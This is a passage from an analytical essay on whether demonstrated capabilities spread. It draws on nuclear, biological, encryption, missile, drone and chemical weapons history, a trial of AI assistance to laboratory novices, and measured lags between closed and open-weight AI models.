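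The Soviet programme had much more to go on than the news of Hiroshima. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of the plutonium weapon. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, chose to copy the American design instead of using his own team's because it was safer. The work still took four years. When Khariton asked for 70 people for the new design laboratory, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work", since his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Khariton had some reason to play down the spies and credit his own people, and the stolen description did reduce the work by giving his team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches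 in parallel.

Britain had people as well as documents. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, they helped write a manual from memory, hoping it would spare Britain the laborious work the Americans had done. They knew the bomb's components and principles, but between them they had not taken part in every job at the laboratory, and they often did not know how to make what they could describe. Early plans for Britain's whole atomic research establishment had allowed for fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

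Comparing two American laboratories avoids the differences between countries. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, whose staff had access to the designs and data from Los Alamos. Their first two bombs, tested in 1953, failed so badly that one left its supporting tower standing. Dennis takes this as a sign of how hard it was to succeed without experience, but Livermore had deliberately tried new designs instead of copying proven ones. The first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit is evidence against a strong version of their own view.

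The designers they interviewed thought experience was indispensable. A new designer with the right scientific background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good ones. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and gave up. The designers had an interest in stressing experience, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and wanted to show that written knowledge was not enough. But neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge.

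### Uninventing the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. People usually assume they can't be, because the knowledge of how to make them will always exist, but documents preserve only the explicit part of that knowledge. If everyone stopped designing and making the weapons for long enough, say two generations, the people with the skills would die without having trained successors. A government that wanted the bomb again would then have to reinvent much of it, even if it had the old diagrams.

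They qualified the claim themselves. The world would still know that nuclear weapons were possible, which would encourage anyone trying to rebuild them. Related skills would survive in civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives. And somebody might find a cruder and easier route than the large state programmes had taken. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that a small group that obtained the nuclear material could make a crude weapon with ordinary equipment, though nobody is known to have tried. Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, dismissed Taylor's argument as a myth, and Taylor later put his name to an analysis that put more emphasis on the skills such a group would lack.

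For these reasons, MacKenzie and Spinardi compared tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without necessarily stopping them. In *Studies in Intelligence*, a CIA journal, Dennis similarly called the lack of such knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. Lacking it makes early failures more likely and gives other governments time to respond. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last. A country would also have to dismantle the materials and institutions that support its weapons and change what the weapons mean to people.

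Tacit knowledge can also become less necessary as technology improves, so a skill barrier may disappear even if nobody trains more experts. Dennis's example is PCR, a technique for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers then built the procedure into machines, and laboratory staff now only need to learn to use the machine.

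Iraq's nuclear programme tested how far bought equipment could replace skill. From about the mid-1970s the government spent heavily, collected the published literature and bought specialised machinery from many Western companies. By 1991 it still had no bomb, and its greatest weakness was a lack of skilled staff. But Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq to turn to uranium enrichment, a considerably harder way to get material for a bomb.

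A missing skill may be quite small. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers had all the materials they needed for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but the machines kept destroying themselves. By trial and error, and without outside help, the engineers found the cause. Nobody had told the technicians to wear gloves when assembling the parts, and traces of sweat from their hands were enough to unbalance the machines. The mistake probably delayed Iran by several weeks. Many such problems can add years to a project, but anyone able to keep trying may be able to solve each one.

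### Biological weapons as a second case

Biological weapons have proved hard to develop, although they might seem to fit the proliferation argument better than nuclear ones because they require no rare metal or giant enrichment plant. The Soviet Union struggled with them despite running an enormous secret programme. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) concludes that developing such weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely produces the expected results however much a government spends. The book examines the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and that of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, and draws on interviews with people who had worked in the Soviet and American ones.

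Many assessments of the danger from bioweapons focus on whether a group can acquire the organism, the equipment and the scientific information. Ouagrham-Gormley disputes that this early stage is decisive, as the physician Adalja (2015) explains in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, because a group can acquire all three and still fail to make a weapon. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, supports her view. It found that money, recipes, equipment and buildings were not enough, because the work also depended on skills the staff had built up over years.

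The way people work together affects whether they acquire such skills. In an article that preceded the book, Ouagrham-Gormley traced the success or failure of programmes to how their leaders organised the work, managed the staff and shaped relations between them. Secrecy made all of this harder. To avoid discovery, leaders have to limit who knows what and who may talk to whom, which prevents members from learning from one another. A scientist may never hear that a colleague in the next building has already solved his problem.

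Aum Shinrikyo had the same difficulties on a smaller scale. The cult was wealthy and had scientifically trained members, but it had to hide its work and could draw only on its own believers. Its biological attacks failed, but it also made a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people with it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Since the cult had the same motive in both cases, the different results suggest that the difficulty of the particular technology mattered a great deal.

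These cases are decades old, and laboratory equipment has improved a lot since then, so they do not show how much skill a similar group would need now.

### Can AI supply the missing skill?

A chatbot might weaken the barrier in a way that a textbook cannot, because it can answer questions about a particular failed experiment, as an experienced colleague would. Ouagrham-Gormley thought that AI and other new technologies do not remove the barrier, according to a summary of an interview with her by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches. Her reason was that the new tools themselves require new forms of expertise. She was judging the tools of early 2024, and AI models have become far more capable since.

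The more direct evidence comes from a randomised trial. Language models had been scoring well on written biology tests, but there were few studies of whether they help people do laboratory work, and those had ten or fewer participants or covered only a short period. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with or without language models. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Independent judges assessed the results, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned which group was which.

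On the main outcome, 5.2% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. With about 76 people in each group, that is four people compared with five. The researchers also combined the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

The trial doesn't support the idea that these models turned beginners into competent virologists, but it is much weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people succeeded in either group that even a doubling from five to ten could fairly easily have been due to chance. The estimate for individual tasks is more informative because more people completed them, and it leans towards a modest benefit.

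The models also date from mid-2025, so we cannot assume the result holds for those of late 2026. The participants also did not have to hide from the police, obtain materials illegally or manage frightened colleagues, as a real group might. Ouagrham-Gormley's historical cases suggest that such problems can ruin a programme even when its members are well trained. But the trial tested beginners, so it provides little evidence about a group that already included a skilled biologist, which might need a different sort of help from AI and get more out of it.

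### How much skill AI development itself requires

How far AI spreads also depends on how much tacit knowledge people need to build a model. Developers have to choose and clean the data, work out why a training run has gone wrong, and judge which results from small experiments will hold at a much larger scale. People who have done this work before will probably do it better than people who have only read about it. A government or company that has the chips and the published research may therefore still have a lot to learn.

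But AI developers can learn by trial and error more easily than bomb designers could. Nuclear tests were rare and expensive, and the explosion destroyed nearby instruments. An AI developer can train many small models, keep complete records, and examine each model afterwards. However, only a few organisations can afford to practise the largest training runs.

A finished AI model is also much easier to reproduce than a finished bomb. Soviet scientists needed four years to turn a stolen description of a bomb into a weapon, whereas a copy of a model's weights is the model itself. People who download or steal the weights get the results of the developers' skill without having to learn it, much as a laboratory does when it buys a PCR machine. Tacit knowledge is therefore mainly an obstacle to people who want to build a comparable model independently or substantially improve one they have obtained.

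Published papers reduce that obstacle because other developers can learn from them which methods worked. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design that OpenAI then used as the basis for its GPT models. OpenAI did not have to discover the design, but it still had to learn how to train transformers at a much larger scale.

Staff who change employers can take with them knowledge that papers leave out. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. Both groups started with experience that would have taken a newcomer years to acquire, although they also had to raise money and obtain chips. A small group may not bring all the knowledge it needs, however. The British bomb programme had twenty veterans of Los Alamos, but they could not reproduce everything that thousands of people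 had done there.

The nuclear record also suggests that a government trying to stop expertise from spreading could watch the wrong people. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for programmes to keep Soviet weapons scientists from selling their expertise abroad. It feared a mass departure to hostile states, which never happened. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states had almost always relied on their own citizens, many of whom had trained in foreign laboratories and then gone home. Iran may be a partial exception, since Dennis cites reports that it brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to instruct its engineers. But Russia had also trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites by 2003. If AI expertise spreads in a similar way, a country that worries only about rivals poaching its senior researchers will overlook the students and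 junior engineers who train there and then go home.

Restricting publication and the movement of staff would also slow the country that imposed the restrictions. During the Second World War, an equation that Wiener had helped to solve came up in three separate American military projects. Secrecy rules prevented the teams from sharing the solution, so each had to find it separately, and they lost at least six months to a year. Wiener doubted that an enemy who obtained the work could have done as much damage with it as the secrecy did. To judge and use the results, the enemy would also have needed to join the conversations scientists were having in breach of the rules.

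## How far weapons and dual-use technologies have spread

The American, Soviet, British, French and Chinese bomb programmes all succeeded, so they show how long it can take to reproduce a demonstrated weapon but not how often people fail or never try. A fair test of the proliferation argument has to include governments that gave up, and technologies other than nuclear weapons, because encryption, missiles and drones spread much further than the bomb did.

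### Kennedy's forecast and the count today

The best-known forecast of nuclear proliferation came from President John F. Kennedy, when four countries had tested the bomb. Explaining why he kept seeking a ban on nuclear tests, Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with such weapons. He had warned earlier that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003).

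Five countries had nuclear weapons at the end of 1964, and about seven did in 1975. China first tested a device in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, according to the historian Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*. Most experts believe that Israel has had nuclear weapons since the 1960s, though Israel does not admit it. Today nine countries have them, with an estimated total of 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). No other country has acquired them in the twenty years since North Korea's test.

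Kennedy qualified his forecast for 1970 with the words "unless we are successful". He was describing what might happen without an agreement, and governments later reached several. The small number of nuclear-armed states therefore doesn't prove that he misjudged the danger, but it is evidence against the view that nuclear weapons were bound to spread whatever governments did.

Counting attempts to build nuclear weapons is more informative than counting arsenals. *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) found that about 31 countries had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen launched one (sixteen according to another published summary of the study), and ten acquired deliverable weapons. So about a third of the countries that explored a programme acquired the bomb, as did about 60% of those that launched one. More than 150 other countries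 never seriously considered it.

How long it took others to build the bomb after 1945 also depended greatly on who was trying. The Soviet Union, a rival great power, needed four years, and within 19 years five countries had the bomb. North Korea, the most recent country to build one, tested its first device 61 years after the first American test. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or company has built one in 81 years. These dates support only the weakest version of the proliferation argument, that some other state will eventually succeed.

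Of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, only South Africa has given them up. It began its programme in 1974 and had six bombs fifteen years later, at a cost of about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A First in the Age of the Atom*. Each contained 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the six bombs and an unfinished seventh destroyed in February 1990, but didn't tell parliament about them until March 1993. International inspectors then confirmed that South Africa had dismantled the programme, according to NTI, a nonprofit that tracks such weapons.

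The South African case supports both sides of the argument. A fairly small country under international sanctions secretly built nuclear weapons for a tiny fraction of the Manhattan Project's cost. But its government then decided it was better off without them, and nobody has rebuilt the arsenal, although the country still has people who understand nuclear technology.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

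A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which takes a reactor and a chemical plant to make, or highly enriched uranium, which takes thousands of centrifuges. This makes the material a chokepoint, an input that is necessary, scarce and controllable. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes international nuclear controls as essentially an export cartel, which lets countries have material for power stations but denies it to those that want weapons. Such a cartel works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere.

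The countries that control nuclear technology have not kept all of it from spreading. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a supplier to a European enrichment company, took the company's centrifuge designs home. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya bought a great deal of equipment but never got an enrichment plant working, and it gave up its programme in 2003.

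The chokepoint explains why terrorists have no nuclear bombs better than it explains why some rich countries have none. Japan and Germany both have enrichment plants and plenty of engineers, yet neither has built a bomb. In *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, Levite (2019) asks why many states began pursuing nuclear weapons, or at least considered it, but never acquired them. Part of the answer is hedging, in which a government keeps the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly but does not build one. This gives it some of the security of having a bomb without provoking its neighbours and allies.

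Alliances with the United States gave many capable countries a reason to stop short of nuclear weapons. Israel built a bomb when it was unsure of American support, according to Free Beacon. The United States also used its protection as leverage to press South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1980s to end their weapons work, and both depended on it too much to refuse. If this explanation is right, interest in the bomb should rise when allies lose confidence in America, and there are signs that it has. Free Beacon reports that an overwhelming majority of South Koreans now want their own weapons. SIPRI notes that several European governments, including Germany's, wanted nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain in 2025.

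The effect of the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty is harder to judge. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear states promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty has a good record among its members, though critics point out that more countries have acquired the bomb since it was signed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and South Africa joined only after it had dismantled its weapons. North Korea is the only country that joined, left and then tested a bomb.

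That record may overstate the treaty's effect, because a government that doesn't want the bomb loses little by signing. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to allow for this by estimating how willing each government was to join treaties in general. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. A statistical correction can't capture everything a government privately intends, but the finding makes it less likely that the treaty has no effect. Political support for the treaty has weakened, however. In May 2026 the members' five-yearly review ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

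Some governments have used force instead. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Attackers had time to act because most programmes were slow. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* describes research by the political scientist Vipin Narang, who found that only the United States and the Soviet Union built the bomb in a rapid Manhattan-style effort, which leaves others little chance to intervene. Some other countries, such as Pakistan, built it while a great power that needed their help tolerated their programmes.

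These explanations depend on one another. Low demand left only a few governments to watch, and the need for uranium or plutonium made their programmes slow and hard to hide, so allies and enemies had time to bribe, threaten or bomb them. Neither the treaty nor the chokepoint worked alone, so neither can be expected to have the same result for a technology that many more people want.

### What force did in Iran

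Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days in June 2025. They destroyed or badly damaged all its enrichment plants except possibly one at Isfahan, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the Isfahan plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, on 12 June. The inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. They have still not seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, mentions satellite images of vehicles moving near the tunnels where diplomats suspect the plant is.

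Before the attacks, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. In November, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reported that they could no longer locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. By the IAEA's usual yardstick, the highly enriched uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material from peaceful use, which is far from a finding that Iran is building a weapon.

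The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in late February 2026. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work have not begun. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Savage Minds, 2026). Iranian MPs have since debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says the agency cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

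Iran has not tested a bomb, and the attacks delayed it in the sense that rebuilding the damaged plants would take time. But they also ended most of the inspections that other governments used to judge how close Iran was to a bomb, and gave Iranian politicians a new argument for wanting a deterrent. Nobody outside Iran can currently say whether the delay outweighs these effects.

### The failure to contain encryption

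Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with a secret number, called a key, can read it. Strong encryption was once mostly a tool of governments. In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a key over an open line. Three researchers at MIT soon devised RSA, a practical system for encrypting messages between strangers. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it.

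In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. Copies soon spread abroad. The US government opened a criminal investigation against him and dropped it in 1996 without charges. By then protesters had printed encryption code on T-shirts, and MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The export restrictions on software did not apply to books, so people overseas could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

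American companies could export weak encryption more easily, usually with 40-bit keys. There are 2^40 such keys, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used a network of ordinary computers to find one in eight days. The version that Americans could buy used 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying them all would have taken 2^88 (about 300 trillion trillion) times as long.

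The controls could therefore make exported American products much worse, but they could not remove the method from published papers, which foreign companies used. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Lance Hoffman and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The government also proposed systems that would have let it read private messages, including a telephone chip whose keys officials would hold, but hardly anyone wanted to buy one.

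Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually rolled back the restrictions, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The main relaxation came in 2000. The policy probably kept strong encryption out of many mass-market products for several years. It also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

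The history of public-key encryption gives the proliferation argument even more support. British government mathematicians had worked out the method by 1973 and kept it secret until 1997, but American researchers reached the same results within a few years without any demonstration to copy. Secrecy did not prevent its spread because others could work out the mathematics independently.

### Missiles, drones and chemical weapons

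Germany first launched a ballistic missile successfully in 1942 and used it against Paris and London two years later. About thirty countries now have ballistic missiles, though most have only short-range ones. Many bought them from the Soviet Union. North Korea obtained a few Soviet Scud missiles from Egypt, learned to make its own versions, and then sold missiles to Iran and others. Buyers could skip most of the work of copying the weapon, and any that learned to make it could become suppliers themselves.

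In 1987 seven governments created the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to restrict exports. Its strictest limits apply to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The group now has 35 members, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. American pressure and these controls helped end the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi involvement. They did not stop Iran, Pakistan and North Korea from developing missiles, since those countries could deal with suppliers outside the group. Few countries have intercontinental missiles even now, because these need much more powerful engines and a warhead casing that survives re-entry into the atmosphere. The controls worked best against long-range weapons, which were also the hardest to make.

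Armed drones were rare for about a decade before they became an export product. The United States fired a missile from a Predator drone in a test in February 2001 and used one in Afghanistan that October. For roughly the next ten years, the only other countries known to have armed drones were Britain and Israel. The United States then refused to sell them to several Arab allies, and some of those allies bought Chinese ones instead. China was not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restricts such exports. Turkey was a member, but its popular TB2 drone carried too small a payload to fall under the group's strictest limits. By 2019, about twenty countries had armed drones.

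Small groups used much cheaper drones. By 2017 the Islamic State was dropping grenades on Iraqi troops from hobby drones sold in shops. These had nothing like the range or power of a Predator, but they did part of its job, and no export control on large aircraft could have stopped them. Whether others have reproduced a capability therefore depends on whether the copy has to match the original or only be good enough to kill someone.

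Chemical weapons spread fastest at first. German troops released chlorine gas at Ypres in Belgium in April 1915, and British troops used it against them at Loos five months later. Chlorine was already a common industrial chemical, so an advanced country did not need to build a new industry to make it. Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in war in 1925 but kept making and storing them. Iraq used them heavily against Iran in the 1980s.

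Most countries then gave up chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans possession as well as use, and its inspectors can examine military sites and chemical factories. It has 193 members, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria showed the limits of relying on declarations. It joined in 2013, but investigators from the UN and the convention's own inspectorate later found that its government had used sarin again in 2017.

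Many countries could still make chemical weapons. Their armies wanted them less because troops could wear masks, the wind could blow gas back, and ordinary explosives were usually more useful. The success of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that controls can work even on a technology that is easy to make when most governments don't much want it. But not everyone shared this restraint, as Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo showed.

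| Technology | First demonstration | How far and how fast it spread | Main controls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Five states after 19 years; nine today | Control of uranium and plutonium, treaty and inspections, alliances, force | Slow spread among states; no known terrorist bomb |
| Public-key encryption | Published in 1976 | Free software in worldwide circulation after about 15 years | US export licences, proposals for government access to keys | The United States lifted most controls in 2000 |
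| Ballistic missiles | 1942 | About 30 states over several decades | Export limits from 1987 | Short-range missiles are common and intercontinental ones rare |
| Missile-armed drones | 2001 | About 20 states after 18 years | Export limits and American refusals to sell | Other suppliers took over; small groups armed hobby drones |
| Chemical weapons | 1915 (first large-scale use) | A second army used gas within five months | Ban on use from 1925, ban on possession from 1997 | Most states destroyed their stocks; some attacks continued |

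### What broader studies have found

Economists and political scientists have looked for general patterns, because a few famous cases can mislead. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) uses data on 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, electricity, telephones and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. Records of a technology's first use in a country are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption date from the shape of the later growth in use. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

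The average is of limited use for forecasting how a dangerous capability will spread. A country counts as an adopter once some people there use the technology, even if most do not. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how widely they used them. Factory machines make a country richer through wide use, but a single user of a weapon may be enough to cause a disaster, so the date of first adoption matters more for weapons.

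Military technology is harder to adopt because an army may have to reorganise itself as well as buy equipment. Michael Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argued that who adopts a military innovation depends mainly on how much it costs and how far an organisation has to change to use it. Civilian uses reduce the cost because companies pay for part of the development. He tested the theory on battle fleets, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing.

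Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organizational change. Britain had a ship with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and the Second World War showed everyone what carriers could do, yet very few navies have ever operated large ones well. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but a group must recruit and train people in a new way and justify their deaths to its supporters. Horowitz found that young groups took it up more readily than old ones with settled habits. The Provisional IRA, for example, had experienced bomb-makers but never adopted suicide attacks as a method. So a low price alone does not ensure that everyone who could use a weapon will.

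Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that the most advanced weapons have become harder to imitate. They compare Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany had a comparable battleship in service within about three years. The F-22 entered service in 2005, but its Chinese rival, the J-20, did not do so until 2017, even though China could use stolen American data and buy many components on the world market. Gilli and Gilli judge the J-20 still inferior, particularly in its engines. They attribute China's greater difficulty to the enormous number of parts that must work together in a modern aircraft and the experience engineers need to make them do so.

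This agrees with what weapons designers said about tacit knowledge, but it rests mainly on two cases, and the two aircraft have never fought each other. It is also about matching the best weapons, and China did not need to match the F-22 exactly to get a stealth fighter that its neighbours have to take seriously.

Drones are a harder test of the argument. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Gilli and Gilli expected that few countries would build advanced drones and use them effectively, because these need satellite links, trained analysts and well-organised support. They were right that only a few countries can run a worldwide drone campaign as the United States does. But Azerbaijan used imported drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour in 2020, and both sides in Ukraine have since used huge numbers of cheap ones. Gilli and Gilli underestimated how much damage people could do with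 simpler systems, and how readily others would sell to them.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz's *Droning On* (2017) examined which countries obtained drones from 1994 to 2011. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorist threat were more likely to seek advanced drones, and technical ability also mattered. *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), which they wrote with Joshua Schwartz, extended the data to 2019 and found that non-democracies became more likely than democracies to obtain armed drones once China began exporting them. American refusals to sell had held back many potential buyers only while there was no other seller. China's exports raised many countries' chances of obtaining armed drones at the same time, so their decisions were not independent.

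### Forgotten failures and secret successes

The historical argument that demonstrated technologies always spread relies on a biased sample. People remember the telephone and the atomic bomb and forget most of what nobody copied. Suppose that 40 of 100 demonstrated capabilities spread, and that people remember 90% of those but only 20% of the other 60. They will remember 36 that spread and 12 that did not, and will conclude that 75% spread when only 40% did.

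The crewed Moon landings are a conspicuous example of a feat that no other country has reproduced. Twelve Americans walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and then the United States stopped. Several other countries could have afforded a long programme but did not think being second was worth the money. Comin and Hobijn's data have a related weakness, because they cover only technologies that became important enough for many countries to keep statistics on them. A similar study of all inventions would include many that never spread.

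Records of failed weapons programmes are also unreliable, because governments hide failures and researchers disagree about what counts as a programme. President Tito of Yugoslavia ordered a nuclear weapons project in 1974, yet a widely used dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way lists the country as having only explored the idea, apparently because the project came to nothing. If researchers count failed programmes as explorations, the success rate looks higher than it was, and one or two such decisions matter when there are only 16 or 17 programmes in total.

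Secrecy can also hide successes, so some capabilities may have spread further than the public record suggests. A researcher who listed the nuclear powers in 1989 could easily have left out South Africa, and one who wrote a history of encryption before 1997 would not have known about the British discovery.

Other technologies look as if they never spread only because too little time has passed. In the early 1960s the United States tested engines for a nuclear-powered cruise missile, then cancelled the project. For decades it was a good example of a weapon nobody else wanted. Russia then developed its own, the Burevestnik, and after several failures claimed a flight of more than 14,000 kilometres in 2025, according to SIPRI. Sixty years is a long delay, but the American decision to stop did not keep another country from developing the weapon.

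The same caution applies to the fact that no terrorist group has built a nuclear bomb. If the chance of some group building one were a constant 3.6% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 81 years. So the record makes a much higher annual chance unlikely, but cannot rule out one of a few per cent. At 3.6% a year, the chance of at least one in the next fifty years would be about 84%. Evidence about materials and skills is a better reason than the record to think the true chance is much lower.

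### Which features AI shares

The clearest difference between the technologies that spread slowly and those that spread quickly is that the slow ones had a physical bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, because its core methods are well known. AI Frontiers considers advanced chips the closest thing, since one company in Taiwan makes most of them and depends on machines from one Dutch supplier, but it points to large-scale smuggling and expects competitors to catch up in time. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim seems slightly too strong for training the largest models, which requires great numbers of these chips, but it is much nearer the truth for running a finished model, which requires far fewer.

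Scale also limits the spread of a technology. Enrichment plants and carrier fleets are expensive and hard to hide, so few actors attempt them, and others can notice before they are finished. A data centre big enough to train a frontier model is also expensive and hard to hide, but a criminal can download an open-weight model without building one.

AI differs most from nuclear weapons in how easily it can be copied. Like PGP, model weights can be copied for almost nothing, and a copy works as well as the original. Even a country that sells drones has to build another one for each new customer.

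Small groups could afford to use drones in war because phone and toy makers had already paid to develop cheap cameras, batteries and motors. Consumer products gave no comparable help to makers of nuclear weapons. Horowitz's point about civilian uses applies strongly to AI, because companies spend vast sums on it for commercial reasons, and what they learn about making models cheaper can also help people who intend harm.

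Demand for AI is also far higher than demand for nuclear or chemical weapons. Most governments could do without nuclear weapons because they had little use for them, and nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI Frontiers stresses that AI is useful in nearly every industry. This weakens the comparison with chemical weapons in particular, because generals hardly wanted the gas shells their governments destroyed, while giving up advanced AI would mean abandoning a large part of a government's economic plans. Demand for models without safeguards is smaller than demand for AI in general, but such models benefit from the same research and equipment.

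Even for nuclear weapons, enforcement has been slow, expensive and sometimes violent. Kapoor and Narayanan note that it took the IAEA, the treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. They add that controls on AI would need constant revision as models became cheaper to train, whereas governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear controls every few years. Inspectors can weigh uranium and look for traces of it, but finding every copy of a file is a different task, and the history of PGP gives little reason for optimism about it.

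AI Frontiers points out that the value of an AI model depends on how it compares with others, while even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. In competition between states, an imitator a year behind may therefore gain little advantage over the leader, which might reduce the harm from AI's spread. But a model that is good enough to help somebody make a biological weapon will still be good enough after better models have appeared, unless people have built new defences in the meantime.

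On this evidence, the history of nuclear weapons is a reasonable guide to how hard it is to build a frontier model independently, though AI has more builders and weaker controls. The history of encryption is a better guide to what happens after someone publishes a model's weights. The proliferation argument is much stronger there, because once one developer has repeated the original feat and published the weights, others can use them without repeating it.

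## How quickly AI capabilities are reproduced

How much protection a safeguard on a closed model provides depends partly on how soon an equally capable open-weight model appears. Researchers can measure this lag more precisely than historians can measure the spread of bombs or drones, because developers release new models every few weeks and outsiders test most of them. Recent measurements range from about three to ten months.

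### How to measure a lag

Most measurements use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score models. A researcher chooses a score, notes when a closed model first reached it, and counts the months until an open-weight model does the same. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that reached several of the scores o1-preview had been first to reach, so the lag for those scores was 4.3 months. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the developers of a coding benchmark called WeirdML, collects about 110 such measurements from 17 benchmarks.

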